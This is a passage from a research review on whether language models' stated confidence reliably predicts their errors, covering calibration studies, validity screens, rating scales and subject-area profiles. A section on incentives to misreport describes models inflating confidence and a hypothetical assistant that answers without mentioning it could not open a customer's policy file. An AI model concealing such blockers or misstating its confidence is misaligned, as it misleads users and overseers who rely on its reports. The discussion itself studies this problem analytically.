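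Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for this view in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained two models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict their own and each other's correctness on academic questions. From the question alone, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This is weak evidence, because Llama got about 78% of the questions right, so a predictor that always forecast success would have done about as well. There is stronger evidence from the tests in which the predictor also saw Llama's answer, where Qwen judged the answer's correctness more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers.

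They also trained a small Qwen model on the graded answers of eight models. For answers by Gemma3-27B, the Qwen model's predictions had a Type-2 AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for Gemma's own stated confidence. The Qwen model had an advantage because it had seen thousands of graded answers. Still, a record of past results was a better guide to whether Gemma's answers were correct than whatever private access Gemma had.

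### What such a filter catches

Shared difficulty alone can produce respectable scores. Suppose the insurance assistant receives 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard. It gets 95% of the easy ones right and 60% of the hard ones. Its confidence depends only on whether a question is easy or hard.

The assistant makes 25 errors on easy questions and 200 on hard ones. Sending the hard half to an employee catches 200 of the 225 errors, and the AUROC is 0.75. That is about as good as several signals that defenders of the safeguard cite, although question difficulty contains no information about the assistant itself. The other 25 errors reach customers as high-confidence answers. A stricter threshold can catch them only if the employee also reads all 500 easy questions.

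Those 25 are likely to include the errors specific to this model, such as a false belief about one product that it picked up in training. A second model's confidence would add little here, because that model would also rate the question as easy. Pooling judgments across models can, however, give a better estimate of how hard a question is. Moran and Whiting asked one or two representative models per benchmark the same yes-or-no question 20 times, and compared the share of yeses with the average judgment of all the models. The average predicted the model's own correctness better in six of seven comparisons. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 for the average and 0.62 for the model itself.

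The company does have a reason to investigate if a second model knows the product and its *answer* contradicts the first model's. Xiao and colleagues' result with Qwen suggests that a second answer is worth paying for when the second model knows more than the first.

### How a model produces the number

Research at Google DeepMind suggests that models do not make up their stated confidence on request, although the sceptical case might seem to imply that they do. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose activations they could read and alter. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence.

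The researchers took the activations at the line break just after a low-confidence answer and inserted them at the same point after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. At that line break the model has not yet processed the request for a rating, so it must have already formed some assessment of the answer. When the researchers blocked the model's attention to the question and answer while it wrote the rating, the rating barely changed.

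Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures of token probability together explained 10%. So stated confidence isn't just a readout of how fluent the answer was. But it predicted correctness less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. The experiment also had no second model rating Gemma's answers, so the results don't rule out that Gemma was assessing how well an answer fits a question in a way any similar model could.

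In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same internal assessment helps a model catch its mistakes. They had Gemma answer about 7,200 trivia questions, state its confidence, and later judge whether each answer was correct. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.74), while token probability did no better than chance (0.48). Gemma's activations also weakly predicted which errors it could go on to fix.

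Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. When it rejected an answer, the answer was wrong roughly five times in six. Its acceptances were less informative, since about 82% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with about 76% of all its answers. Gemma was also better at rejecting plausible wrong answers supplied by the researchers than at rejecting its own. This is partly because its own errors are, by construction, the answers it gave the highest probability. Still, the difference suggests a general skill at checking answers more than special access to its own.

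*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a third paper, complicates the first two. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence, then decided whether to give each answer to a user or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For the four models that didn't reason at length, its AUROC for correctness was between 0.51 and 0.68, excluding one case in which a model gave 100 almost every time. Token probability scored between 0.62 and 0.80.

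Kumaran then took the confidence those four models had stated, using one of ten verbal labels, and removed the part that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (0.49). All the models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, so the decision was related to correctness. In reasoning models, stated confidence was also the better predictor of correctness in four of seven comparisons. But on this evidence, stated confidence is largely a forecast of the model's own behavior.

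That is a kind of self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of itself similarly help others predict what it will do, and help more than explanations written by a different model, even a stronger one. But someone can be certain that they will say Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that certainty doesn't help them find out that the capital is Canberra.

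### Tests of self-knowledge in behavior

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used methods from research on animals instead of self-reports. In his Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on earlier questions. It then chooses whether to answer each new question or hand it over to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible for the team. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should hand over the questions it would get wrong.

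Such a model might also just delegate questions that look hard, so Ackerman controlled for topic, length and similar cues, and where possible for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still delegated more often on questions they had previously got wrong, but the effect was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed an effect on every set. Newer models did better. These controls account for how hard a question would seem to people, which may differ from how hard it is for other models.

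Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, held difficulty fixed. In one task, a model chose which of two patches in an image had the higher contrast. The researchers made many images with the same difference in contrast but different random noise. Among these, the model was more often right when it scored one option far above the other, so the gap between the scores reflected more than the difficulty the researchers had set. But the gap came from the model's token scores, not from its stated confidence, and noise that misleads one model might also mislead others.

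Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, came closer to ruling out shared difficulty as an explanation. They taught a model invented facts, then trained it on ordinary trivia to say whether it knew an answer. This training also improved its judgments about whether it knew the invented facts, even though it had never practiced such judgments on them. A general sense of what language models know would not cover facts that only this model had learned, but some invented questions may still have looked easier than others.

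They also tested commercial models without this training, asking "do you know this?" in one conversation and the question itself in another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 93% of the trivia questions right. Releasing only the answers it claimed to know would have cut the error rate from 6.8% to 4.4%. But it would also have withheld 18% of the answers, and about four in five of those were right.

The test that best matches the sceptics' objection compares a model with other models on questions where they differ. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained similar probes to make the same prediction from other models' activations. On the full test sets, the model's own activations usually gave no better predictions than the other models' did. However, the models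 were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe on one model could do well on another just by predicting the shared result.

Ashuach and colleagues looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the best rival probe did, closing about 5% of the distance between that probe's score and a perfect one. They had no advantage in mathematics. This makes sense if answering a factual question correctly depends on what a particular model memorized, while success in mathematics depends more on the structure of the problem.

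Models do contain some private information about whether they will be right, at least about facts, so a blanket denial would be wrong. But there isn't much of it, and finding it took a probe. The DeepMind studies mostly address a different question, which is where the stated number comes from. To refute Moran and Whiting, someone would have to show that a model's stated confidence picks out its own errors better than another model's estimate does, on questions where the two models differ. None of these studies shows that. The sceptics' result is limited too, since a graded number given after an attempt might have revealed more than a single yes-or-no answer.

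### Incentives to misreport

A model may be able to predict its errors but not report them. Moran and Whiting found information about correctness in models' text that their yes-or-no judgments left out. They fitted a simple formula to surface features of the text a model wrote while judging whether it could answer, including words such as "maybe", "stuck" and "guess". On three of six benchmarks, the formula predicted correctness better than the model's own repeated judgments. For Gemini Flash on legal questions, the formula's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the judgments. This gap doesn't prove concealment, because the formula had learned from graded examples and the model had not, and a yes-or-no answer leaves little room to express doubt.

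Training can make such gaps worse. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks reward guessing. Moran and Whiting argue that reinforcement learning also does so on problems with checkable answers, where declining to answer earns no more than a wrong answer.

Training that grades only the answer rewards guessing, but it doesn't quite reward false confidence. A model that guesses and then writes "20%" gets the same score as one that writes "90%", so the stated number drifts. A developer can change this by subtracting the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, as in the Brier score. A model with a 20% chance of being right would then lose 0.65 points on average by writing "90%" and only 0.16 by writing "20%". Moran and Whiting point to several attempts to build calibration into training rewards. They also found that models that readily said yes on one benchmark tended to do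 so on others, as one would expect if readiness to say yes were a general tendency that training could change.

Recalibration can remove consistent exaggeration, whatever its cause. Exaggeration that varies with the situation is harder to correct, for instance if a model inflates its confidence only when it has failed to do part of the task.

A model can also fail to be candid without stating a number, for example by handing in its work without mentioning that a missing file blocked part of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, includes a section headed "Blocker Deception". An omission alone doesn't establish an intention to deceive, since the model may have lost track of the problem or treated it as unimportant.

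Suppose the insurance assistant can't open a customer's policy and answers from the company's standard terms instead. Most policies follow those terms, so the assistant's stated confidence of 90% may be perfectly calibrated, but the customer would still want to know that it hadn't read the policy. The company would never discover this by grading the answers. It would have to withhold a policy file on purpose and check whether the assistant says the file is missing.

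## The view that a confidence score holds only for the conditions it was measured under

A third group of researchers thinks the question of whether a model's confidence can be trusted is too general to have one answer, whereas defenders and sceptics of confidence signals both make claims about language models in general. This group thinks a confidence test describes a particular combination of model, question set, way of asking for confidence and threshold, and that the result may no longer hold if any of the four changes. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, calls validity "a property of the model–probe–task interaction", where the probe is the request for confidence.

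On this view, if the insurance company tested its assistant by asking for ratings from 0 to 100 on trivia questions, it would still know little about how the assistant responds when asked to keep or withdraw an answer about a policy. The same caution applies to the sceptics' evidence, since a result from yes-or-no questions may not extend to numerical ratings.

### A check borrowed from personality tests

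Clinical psychologists have long had to deal with answers that reflect a habit of responding, such as answering "true" to every item on a personality questionnaire. Someone who does this will get scores for various disorders, but the scores mean nothing. Questionnaires such as the MMPI-3 therefore include validity scales to detect such habits. Clinicians check these scales first, and don't interpret the other scores if the validity scales exceed their limits.

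Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, proposes the same order of work for language models, in which the researcher checks whether confidence varies with correctness at all before calculating an AUROC or a calibration error. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from the paper's second version, from November 2026, which corrects serious errors in the first.

The check needs two facts about each answer: whether it was right, and whether the model's confidence in it was high or low. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 452 two-option questions and chose to keep or withdraw each answer. Its published rates correspond to these counts:

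| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 327 | 19 |
| Withdrawn | 78 | 28 |

L is the share of wrong answers that the model kept, here 19/47 = 0.404. Fp is the share of right answers that it withdrew, 78/405 = 0.193. The contrast between them is

Fp − (1 − L) = 0.193 − 0.596 = −0.403

Haiku withdrew 19% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the insurance company sent the 106 withdrawn answers to an employee, they would include 28 of the 47 errors. A random 106 answers would include about 11.

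These are standard statistics under clinical names. The contrast is another way of writing the AUROC of a two-level signal, which is 0.70 here. Cacioli adds rules for turning the statistics into a verdict.

| Pattern | Warning sign | Invalid if |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket confidence | L is 0.95 or more | the 95% interval for L starts above 0.90 |
| Blanket withdrawal | Fp is 0.50 or more | the 95% interval for Fp starts above 0.40 |
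| Inverted confidence | the contrast is above 0 | its whole 95% interval lies above 0 |

When a warning sign appears but the interval is too wide to confirm it, the verdict is Indeterminate. A signal is Valid only if there is no warning sign and the whole interval for the contrast lies below zero. Haiku's interval runs from −0.54 to −0.26, so its signal is Valid. An earlier version of the rules did not require the interval to lie below zero, and in simulations it passed about half of the signals that kept 80% of answers at random. The new rules pass 2 to 3% of them.

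### The keep-or-withdraw battery

The 452 questions come from *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), a set of tests adapted from cognitive psychology. One question asks which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100. Another asks whether "some students passed" is technically true when all of them did. The design follows memory experiments in which people answer a question and then decide whether to volunteer the answer. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it is right.

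Of the 20 models tested, 15 had Valid signals, four were Indeterminate and one was Invalid. The counts for three of them show how differently a signal can behave:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept / withdrawn | 327 / 78 | 411 / 17 | 24 / 422 |
| Wrong answers kept / withdrawn | 19 / 28 | 23 / 1 | 0 / 6 |
| Error rate, all answers | 10% | 5% | 1% |
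| Error rate, withdrawn answers | 26% | 6% | 1% |
| Verdict | Valid | Indeterminate | Invalid |

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its answers, and the few it withdrew were no more likely to be wrong than those it kept. Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek-R1 was almost always right but withdrew 95% of its right answers, so a company that reviewed every withdrawn answer would have to review nearly all the model's work. The other two Indeterminate models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no warning sign, but their withdrawals weren't measurably related to correctness either.

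An ordinary significance test on the link between withdrawal and correctness would have picked out the same five models. The screen also gives a reason for each, and the reasons call for different remedies. An operator might ask DeepSeek-R1 for confidence in another way, collect more errors from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and stop using GPT-5.4 nano's signal.

### How many errors a verdict needs

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but the verdict was only Indeterminate because it made so few errors. If a model keeps all n of its wrong answers, the lower end of the 95% interval for L is n/(n + 3.84). This is 0.86 with 24 errors and first passes 0.90 with 35, where it is 0.901. A model that keeps 95% of its wrong answers would need 139 errors to pass 0.90.

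The more accurate a model is, the more questions it takes to collect enough errors to test whether its confidence can be used to detect them. A model that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 700 questions to make 35 errors and about 2,800 to make 139. Half of the 20 models made fewer than 35 errors on this battery.

Cacioli tested how stable the verdicts were by repeating the check on 1,000 random halves of each model's answers. Only six of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Gemma 3 1B, which is Valid on the full set, was Valid in 27% of the halves. A half contains only half the errors, so this probably understates how stable the full verdicts are. But Cacioli also chose several of the rules using these same answers, and nobody has tried them on a fresh set.

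### How declined answers made a model look inverted

In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek-R1's confidence appeared to be inverted, with a correlation of −0.80 between keeping an answer and being right. Accuracy seemed to fall from 85% across all answers to 11% among the tenth with the highest confidence. An operator who believed this would have concluded that relying on R1's confidence was worse than ignoring it.

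The result came from 72 further questions that asked for free-text answers. R1 declined to answer 71 of them. For each refusal, the test software filled in its default values, "keep" and "bet", and the grader counted the missing answer as wrong. This raised R1's error count from six real errors to 77, and the 71 added ones looked like errors made with full confidence. L is therefore 71/77 = 0.92. With Fp at about 0.95, the contrast is 0.95 − 0.08 = +0.87, close to the maximum of 1. Once Cacioli removed the declined answers, R1's accuracy stayed near 98% at every threshold.

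There were other errors of this kind. The automatic grader for the free-text questions compared strings of characters, so it rejected correct answers written in a different notation and accepted 2.7141 for a constant that is 2.7183. By one count, 83 of the 168 answers it marked wrong were correct, though a stricter regrade found somewhat fewer. In a separate set of 0–100 ratings, 980 of the 1,500 values for one model were 50s that the software had inserted when it couldn't find a number. Cacioli found the mistakes with the help of two reviews by Claude and now excludes the free-text questions from the main analysis.

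The episode happens to support the third view. R1's behavior was the same in both versions, and the apparent inversion depended entirely on how the software handled refusals. The conditions under which a confidence signal is measured therefore include the grader and the logging code.

The original battery paper used the same faulty records, so its results need the same caution. It sorted the models into three profiles (blanket confidence, blanket withdrawal and selective withdrawal of wrong answers) and claimed that the more accurate models tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. That claim was weak even before the correction, since Cacioli also reported a correlation of only 0.16 between accuracy and the gap in withdrawal rates. The ranking also depends on how the gap is averaged. The original paper averaged over five groups of questions, which gave Claude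 Sonnet 4.6 a gap of 39 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 a gap of 32, but pooling all 452 questions gives Sonnet 25 and Haiku 40. Sonnet made only 32 errors in total, so a few answers can change a group average substantially.

### The threshold changes the verdict

A rating from 0 to 100 has to become "high" or "low" to fit the two-by-two table, and the cutoff can decide the outcome. Suppose a model gives 99 to its right answers and 80 to its wrong ones. A cutoff of 50 counts every answer as high confidence, which makes the signal Invalid, while a cutoff of 90 separates the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly.

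Real ratings behave much like this. Cacioli applied the screen to 33 models' confidence ratings on up to 1,500 academic questions each. The data had first been collected to compare subject areas. The typical model gave a confidence rating of 90 or more on 91% of the questions. With the cut at 50, the screen classed 24 of the 33 models as Invalid. With the cut between 90 and 95, it classed 28 or 29 as Valid. At 100 most models failed again, because they had rated most of their right answers below 100.

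This also limits what we can conclude from the study of small models that opened this section. All seven of its chatbots, with 3 to 9 billion weights, were classified as Invalid on trivia questions. On average, they gave 92% of their answers a confidence of 95 or more. But Cacioli used an older form of the screen, with the cut at 50. The chatbots' AUROCs were also between 0.53 and 0.68, so most of their confidence signals contained at least some information.

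Passing at a high cut point doesn't guarantee much either. Gemma 3 12B was Valid at 95 with an AUROC of 0.505, which is practically chance. A researcher who tries six cut points also has six opportunities to pass by luck, so Cacioli recommends choosing one in advance, preferably the threshold the deployed system will use. For the insurance company, that would be 90.

### Asking in a different form

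DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking were the three models whose keep-or-withdraw signals were Invalid or looked like blanket confidence. Their numerical ratings did well on the academic questions, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.77. Three Gemma models had Valid keep-or-withdraw signals, but their numerical ratings had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.57. Across 20 models, success in one format was essentially uncorrelated with success in the other (−0.07).

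That comparison changed the questions as well as the format, so the format may not be the only cause. However, when the same 20 models gave 0–100 ratings on a second sample of academic questions, their AUROCs on the two samples had a correlation of 0.88, so new questions of the same kind made little difference when the format stayed the same.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three formats for expressing confidence: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice to answer or pass. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing. They are low partly because 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, so the numbers hardly varied.

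The passes are harder to explain away. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. A model that was really 90% confident should therefore always have answered, but 27% of the cases with a rating of 90 or more ended in a pass. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar conflict in the battery, where it withdrew 37% of its right answers while betting that they were right.

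Changing the format of the confidence rating can also make a model's answers less accurate. In the study of small models, Cacioli replaced the numerical rating with ten verbal categories, and five of the seven models fell below 5% accuracy on questions where accuracy had been at least 59%. The new prompt asked the models to classify "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, which may have led them to skip the answer, so the drop should not be blamed on verbal categories in general. A company that switched to that prompt and monitored only the confidence ratings would miss the drop in accuracy.

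### The rating scale

Even switching from one numerical scale to another can matter. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on academic questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual 0–100 scale, the three numbers each model used most made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of exactly 100 in 68% of cases, and was right in 79% of those.

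Dai and Wang then varied the rating scale. All six models, and a seventh added as a check, had a higher M-ratio when they rated from 0 to 20 than from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2's rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and LLaMA-4-Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. The advantage for GPT-5.2 was the same size when the researchers asked it to act as a forecaster or reversed the labels at the ends of the scale. A scale from 0 to 5 was worse than 0–100 for every model.

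The M-ratios are hard to interpret here because the measure is meant for tasks with two options, whereas these tests included four-option questions and open mathematics problems. Dai and Wang also calculated d′ from the confidence ratings instead of from a separate choice. Their results more strongly support the claim that the scale affects how well high ratings pick out right answers than the claim that a 0–20 scale preserves a particular share of the model's evidence.

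Scales that began at 60 produced a much larger drop, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2. The models mostly kept giving numbers near 100 instead of spreading their ratings over the new range. Part of the drop may come from rescaling, because Dai and Wang converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and used cut points of 0.90 and 0.95. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on a 0–100 scale but 35/40 = 0.875 on a 60–100 scale, so a model that kept writing "95" would move from above the lower cut point to below it.

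### Rewording the request

An operator is more likely to edit a few words of a prompt than to replace the confidence scale. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much confidence changes when the wording changes but the answer's meaning does not. Rewording the instruction to answer the question barely affected stated confidence, with an average standard deviation of 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. Changing the request for confidence had a larger effect, about 9 points. Those changes included synonyms such as "certainty" for "probability", new scales, and lists of verbal phrases. The verbal phrases changed the ratings more than the synonyms did.

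Averages can hide extreme cases. One Mistral model named the element with the symbol Ti under ten wordings of the instruction, and its stated confidence was 100% under five of them and zero under the other five.

Other evidence suggests that small edits are often harmless. In *Look It Up* (2025), two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for a number between 0 and 1 gave ratings that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 over 100 questions. *I-CALM* (2026) reports that four paraphrases of a prompt had no strong effect on GPT-4o mini's stated confidence. The strict form of the third view, that any change makes a measurement worthless, is therefore too strong. However, with a correlation of 0.85, the ratings of individual answers could still cross a threshold when the wording changes.

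Confidence can also be too steady. Xia and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence hardly changed when it gave a different answer to the same question, although at most one of two conflicting answers can be right. Standard scores can miss this problem. The researchers simulated a confidence signal based only on question difficulty, the kind the sceptics describe, and it had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83.

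Token-probability confidence also depends on wording, even though the model is never asked for it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to four sets of questions and kept each answer, its grade and its stated confidence fixed. They changed only the text that preceded the answer when they measured its token probabilities. With just the bare question before the answer, the token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.57, well below the 0.70 of stated confidence. With the prompt that had originally produced the answer, they had an AUROC of 0.76 and were a better signal than stated confidence.

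A researcher could therefore report either signal as the better one using the same answers. In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the ranking of the two signals reversed by more than chance could explain. The order in which the scores ranked the answers changed as well as the level of the scores, so no recalibration formula could turn one set of scores into the other.

The average token-probability confidence also differed, at 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, so a threshold of 0.5 set in one context would make little sense in the other. Most of the change in ranking came from an instruction to give only a short guess, which didn't mention confidence but raised the AUROC from 0.55 to about 0.72. If the insurance company told its assistant to answer briefly, the company would have to set its threshold again, even if every answer stayed the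 same.

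## Do differences between subject areas justify different deployment rules?

The insurance company could keep the same model, prompt and threshold it tested and still get very different results between subjects. Suppose its assistant answers 1,000 questions about car insurance and 1,000 about travel insurance, and gets 100 wrong in each. The threshold releases 85% of the right answers in both subjects, but it releases only 30% of the wrong answers about car insurance, compared with 80% of those about travel insurance.

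| | Car | Travel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers released | 765 | 765 | 1,530 |
| Wrong answers released | 30 | 80 | 110 |
| Error rate among released answers | 3.8% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Errors among withheld answers | 70 of 205 | 20 of 155 | 90 of 360 |

The average error rate of 6.7% among released answers doesn't describe either subject well. Without a threshold, 10% of the travel answers would have been wrong, and employees check 155 of them to lower that rate by half a percentage point. At $5 a check and $50 an error, the threshold cuts the cost of the car questions from $5,000 to $2,525, but the cost of the travel questions only to $4,775. The average also depends on the mix of questions. If travel made up nine in ten questions during the holiday season, the average would rise to 8.9% even if the model did not change.

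The right rule for travel depends on why travel is worse. A higher confidence threshold would correct for simple overconfidence, but if right and wrong travel answers get the same confidence, the company has to find another signal or review every travel answer.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found cases of this before chatbots became common. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), they tested image and text classifiers on five datasets. In one text task, withholding the least confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group, but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. In a task on hair color in photographs, a stricter confidence threshold lowered accuracy in the worst group, because the classifier's most confident answers for that group were wrong more often than its less confident ones.

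### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared subjects directly, using 33 language models from eight families. The work above compared other kinds of groups and used classifiers that were not language models. Cacioli's questions came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Cacioli sorted 56 of the subjects into six groups and drew 250 questions from each group. Each model got one question per conversation, at temperature 0, and had to reply with a letter and a confidence from 0 ("pure guess") to 100 ("certain"). The prompt did not ask for reasoning.

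These results come from the second version (November 2026), which corrects the first. They measure how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, averaged over the 33 models.

| Subject group | Mean Type-2 AUROC | Models for which it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Applied and professional | 0.750 | 15 |
| Factual recall | 0.703 | 7 |
| Social and moral | 0.697 | 4 |
| Humanities and comprehension | 0.688 | 4 |
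| Natural science | 0.662 | 1 |
| Formal reasoning | 0.655 | 2 |

Six groups make 15 pairs, and with that many comparisons some differences will look significant by chance. Cacioli therefore used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. After the correction, four differences were significant: confidence worked better on applied questions than on formal reasoning, natural science, social and moral questions, and the humanities. Confidence also worked better on applied questions than on factual recall, but that difference was not significant after the correction, and neither was any difference among the other five groups.

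Easier questions don't explain the result, since the models were least accurate on the applied questions (83%) and most accurate on the humanities (92%). Cacioli hypothesizes that applied questions, such as those on law and accounting, often depend on a specific fact that a model either knows or doesn't, while on a formal problem a model can follow plausible steps to a wrong answer. The prompt may also have contributed, since asking for the answer first probably hurts more on a mathematics problem than on a legal definition.

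The difference between the top and bottom groups is also smaller in practice than it may sound. Suppose that the confidence of right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, and that the company sets its thresholds to release 85% of the right answers. It would then release about 53% of the wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.750, and about 68% with an AUROC of 0.655. If one answer in ten is wrong overall, errors would make up 6.5% of the released answers in the first case and 8.2% in the second. That might justify somewhat more review of formal questions, but the difference is much smaller than the one between cars and travel.

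### One model's profile

Individual models' scores seem to vary much more between subjects. The most striking case is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose AUROC was 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, slightly worse than chance. Its overall score of 0.712 doesn't show this difference. An operator who believed the two figures would trust the model's confidence on legal questions and ignore it on chemistry.

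But timeouts stopped this run after 981 of the 1,500 questions, so the applied score is based on 17 errors and the science score on only seven. Cacioli argues that the difference isn't sampling noise, because the 95% intervals (0.79 to 0.96 and 0.47 to 0.50) don't overlap. But the science interval is suspiciously narrow for seven errors. An AUROC of 0.485 would result if all seven errors and all but five of the 164 right answers had the same top rating. Cacioli computed the intervals by redrawing answers from the sample, and redrawing seven identical ratings always gives seven identical ratings. If one of the seven had been the lowest rating of all, the AUROC would have been about 0.56. Gemini 2.5 Pro also has the widest spread of the 33 models, and the most extreme result in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck.

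Cacioli tested the stability of the scores by randomly splitting the questions into halves. The models' overall AUROCs correlated at 0.868 between the halves, but the median correlation for the six-subject profiles was only 0.16. A model's best and worst subjects on one half of the questions therefore do little to predict its best and worst subjects on the other.

A few changed results can substantially alter a model's profile across subject areas. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered the same 598 questions twice, three months apart, and 98.5% of its results were the same. Yet its AUROC rose from 0.555 (three errors) to 0.709 (four errors) on natural science, and from 0.609 (three errors) to 0.757 (five errors) on formal reasoning.

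The subject groups are also not very coherent. The average correlation between two subjects was 0.173 whether or not they belonged to the same group. If natural science were a meaningful unit, a model whose confidence works well in physics should tend to do well in chemistry too. An earlier comparison of four models found that their weakest subjects differed, but it used M-ratio, so its profiles can't be directly compared with these.

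### How many errors a profile needs

The 198 combinations of model and subject group have a median of 20 errors each, and 28 of them have fewer than ten. The usual approximation, the Hanley–McNeil formula, shows how imprecise this makes an AUROC. For an AUROC of A, based on R right and W wrong answers, the standard error is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (R − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (W − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] ÷ (R × W)

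With A = 0.70, 230 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the variance is (0.21 + 11.10 + 1.64) ÷ 4,600 = 0.0028. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.053, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80. For a comparison of two such subjects, the standard error of the difference is 0.053 × √2 = 0.075. The margin of error is then about 0.15 either way, and a difference of 0.10 would be well within it.

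To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10, the standard error of the difference has to be about 0.10 ÷ 2.8 = 0.036, or 0.025 for each subject. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so each subject needs (0.053 ÷ 0.025)² ≈ 4.5 times as many answers, which would include roughly 90 errors. A model that is right 92% of the time makes that many errors in about 1,125 questions per subject, and one that is right 96% of the time in about 2,250.

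Adding more correct answers barely reduces the standard error. Doubling them from 230 to 460 would lower it only from 0.053 to 0.051, while doubling the wrong answers from 20 to 40 would lower it to 0.040. An operator may therefore have to deliberately collect difficult questions to get enough wrong answers.

Averaging over 33 models cancels much of the noise, so the ranking of subject groups can be reliable even though single models' profiles are not. Some noise remains because every model answered the same 250 questions per group, and an unrepresentative set could shift all their scores in the same direction. When Cacioli ranked 47 individual subjects, those in the applied group did not reliably rank above the formal and scientific ones. Cacioli advises operators not to set thresholds from a model's profile, and the unreliability of single profiles supports that advice.

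### A false profile

The first version of the study, *Domain-level metacognitive monitoring in frontier LLMs* (2026), reported an applied average of 0.742, close to the corrected 0.750. The correction mattered far more for GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Cacioli had reported that it varied its confidence more than any other model but had an AUROC of only 0.530, and had presented this as a distinct kind of failure.

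But 980 of its 1,500 ratings were the 50s that the software had inserted, and these created the profile. The model itself never gave a rating of 50. Its AUROC was 0.800 on the 518 replies with both a usable answer and a genuine rating.

The filler values hid the signal because only about 35% of the ratings were genuine. Accuracy was nearly the same with and without a genuine rating, so in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, both ratings are genuine only 0.35² = 12% of the time. The other pairs favor the right answer half the time on average. The expected AUROC is therefore 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.54, almost exactly what Cacioli first reported.

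Removing the filler doesn't produce a reliable subject profile either. The model left out its rating on 59% of the science questions and 74% of the factual ones, so the remaining replies aren't a random sample. The formal-reasoning group has only two errors left, and its interval runs from 0.13 to 0.92. An operator could face the same problem if an assistant skipped the rating more often in one subject than in another. The safe rule is to leave a missing rating blank and send the answer to an employee.

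### Two ways for a score to improve

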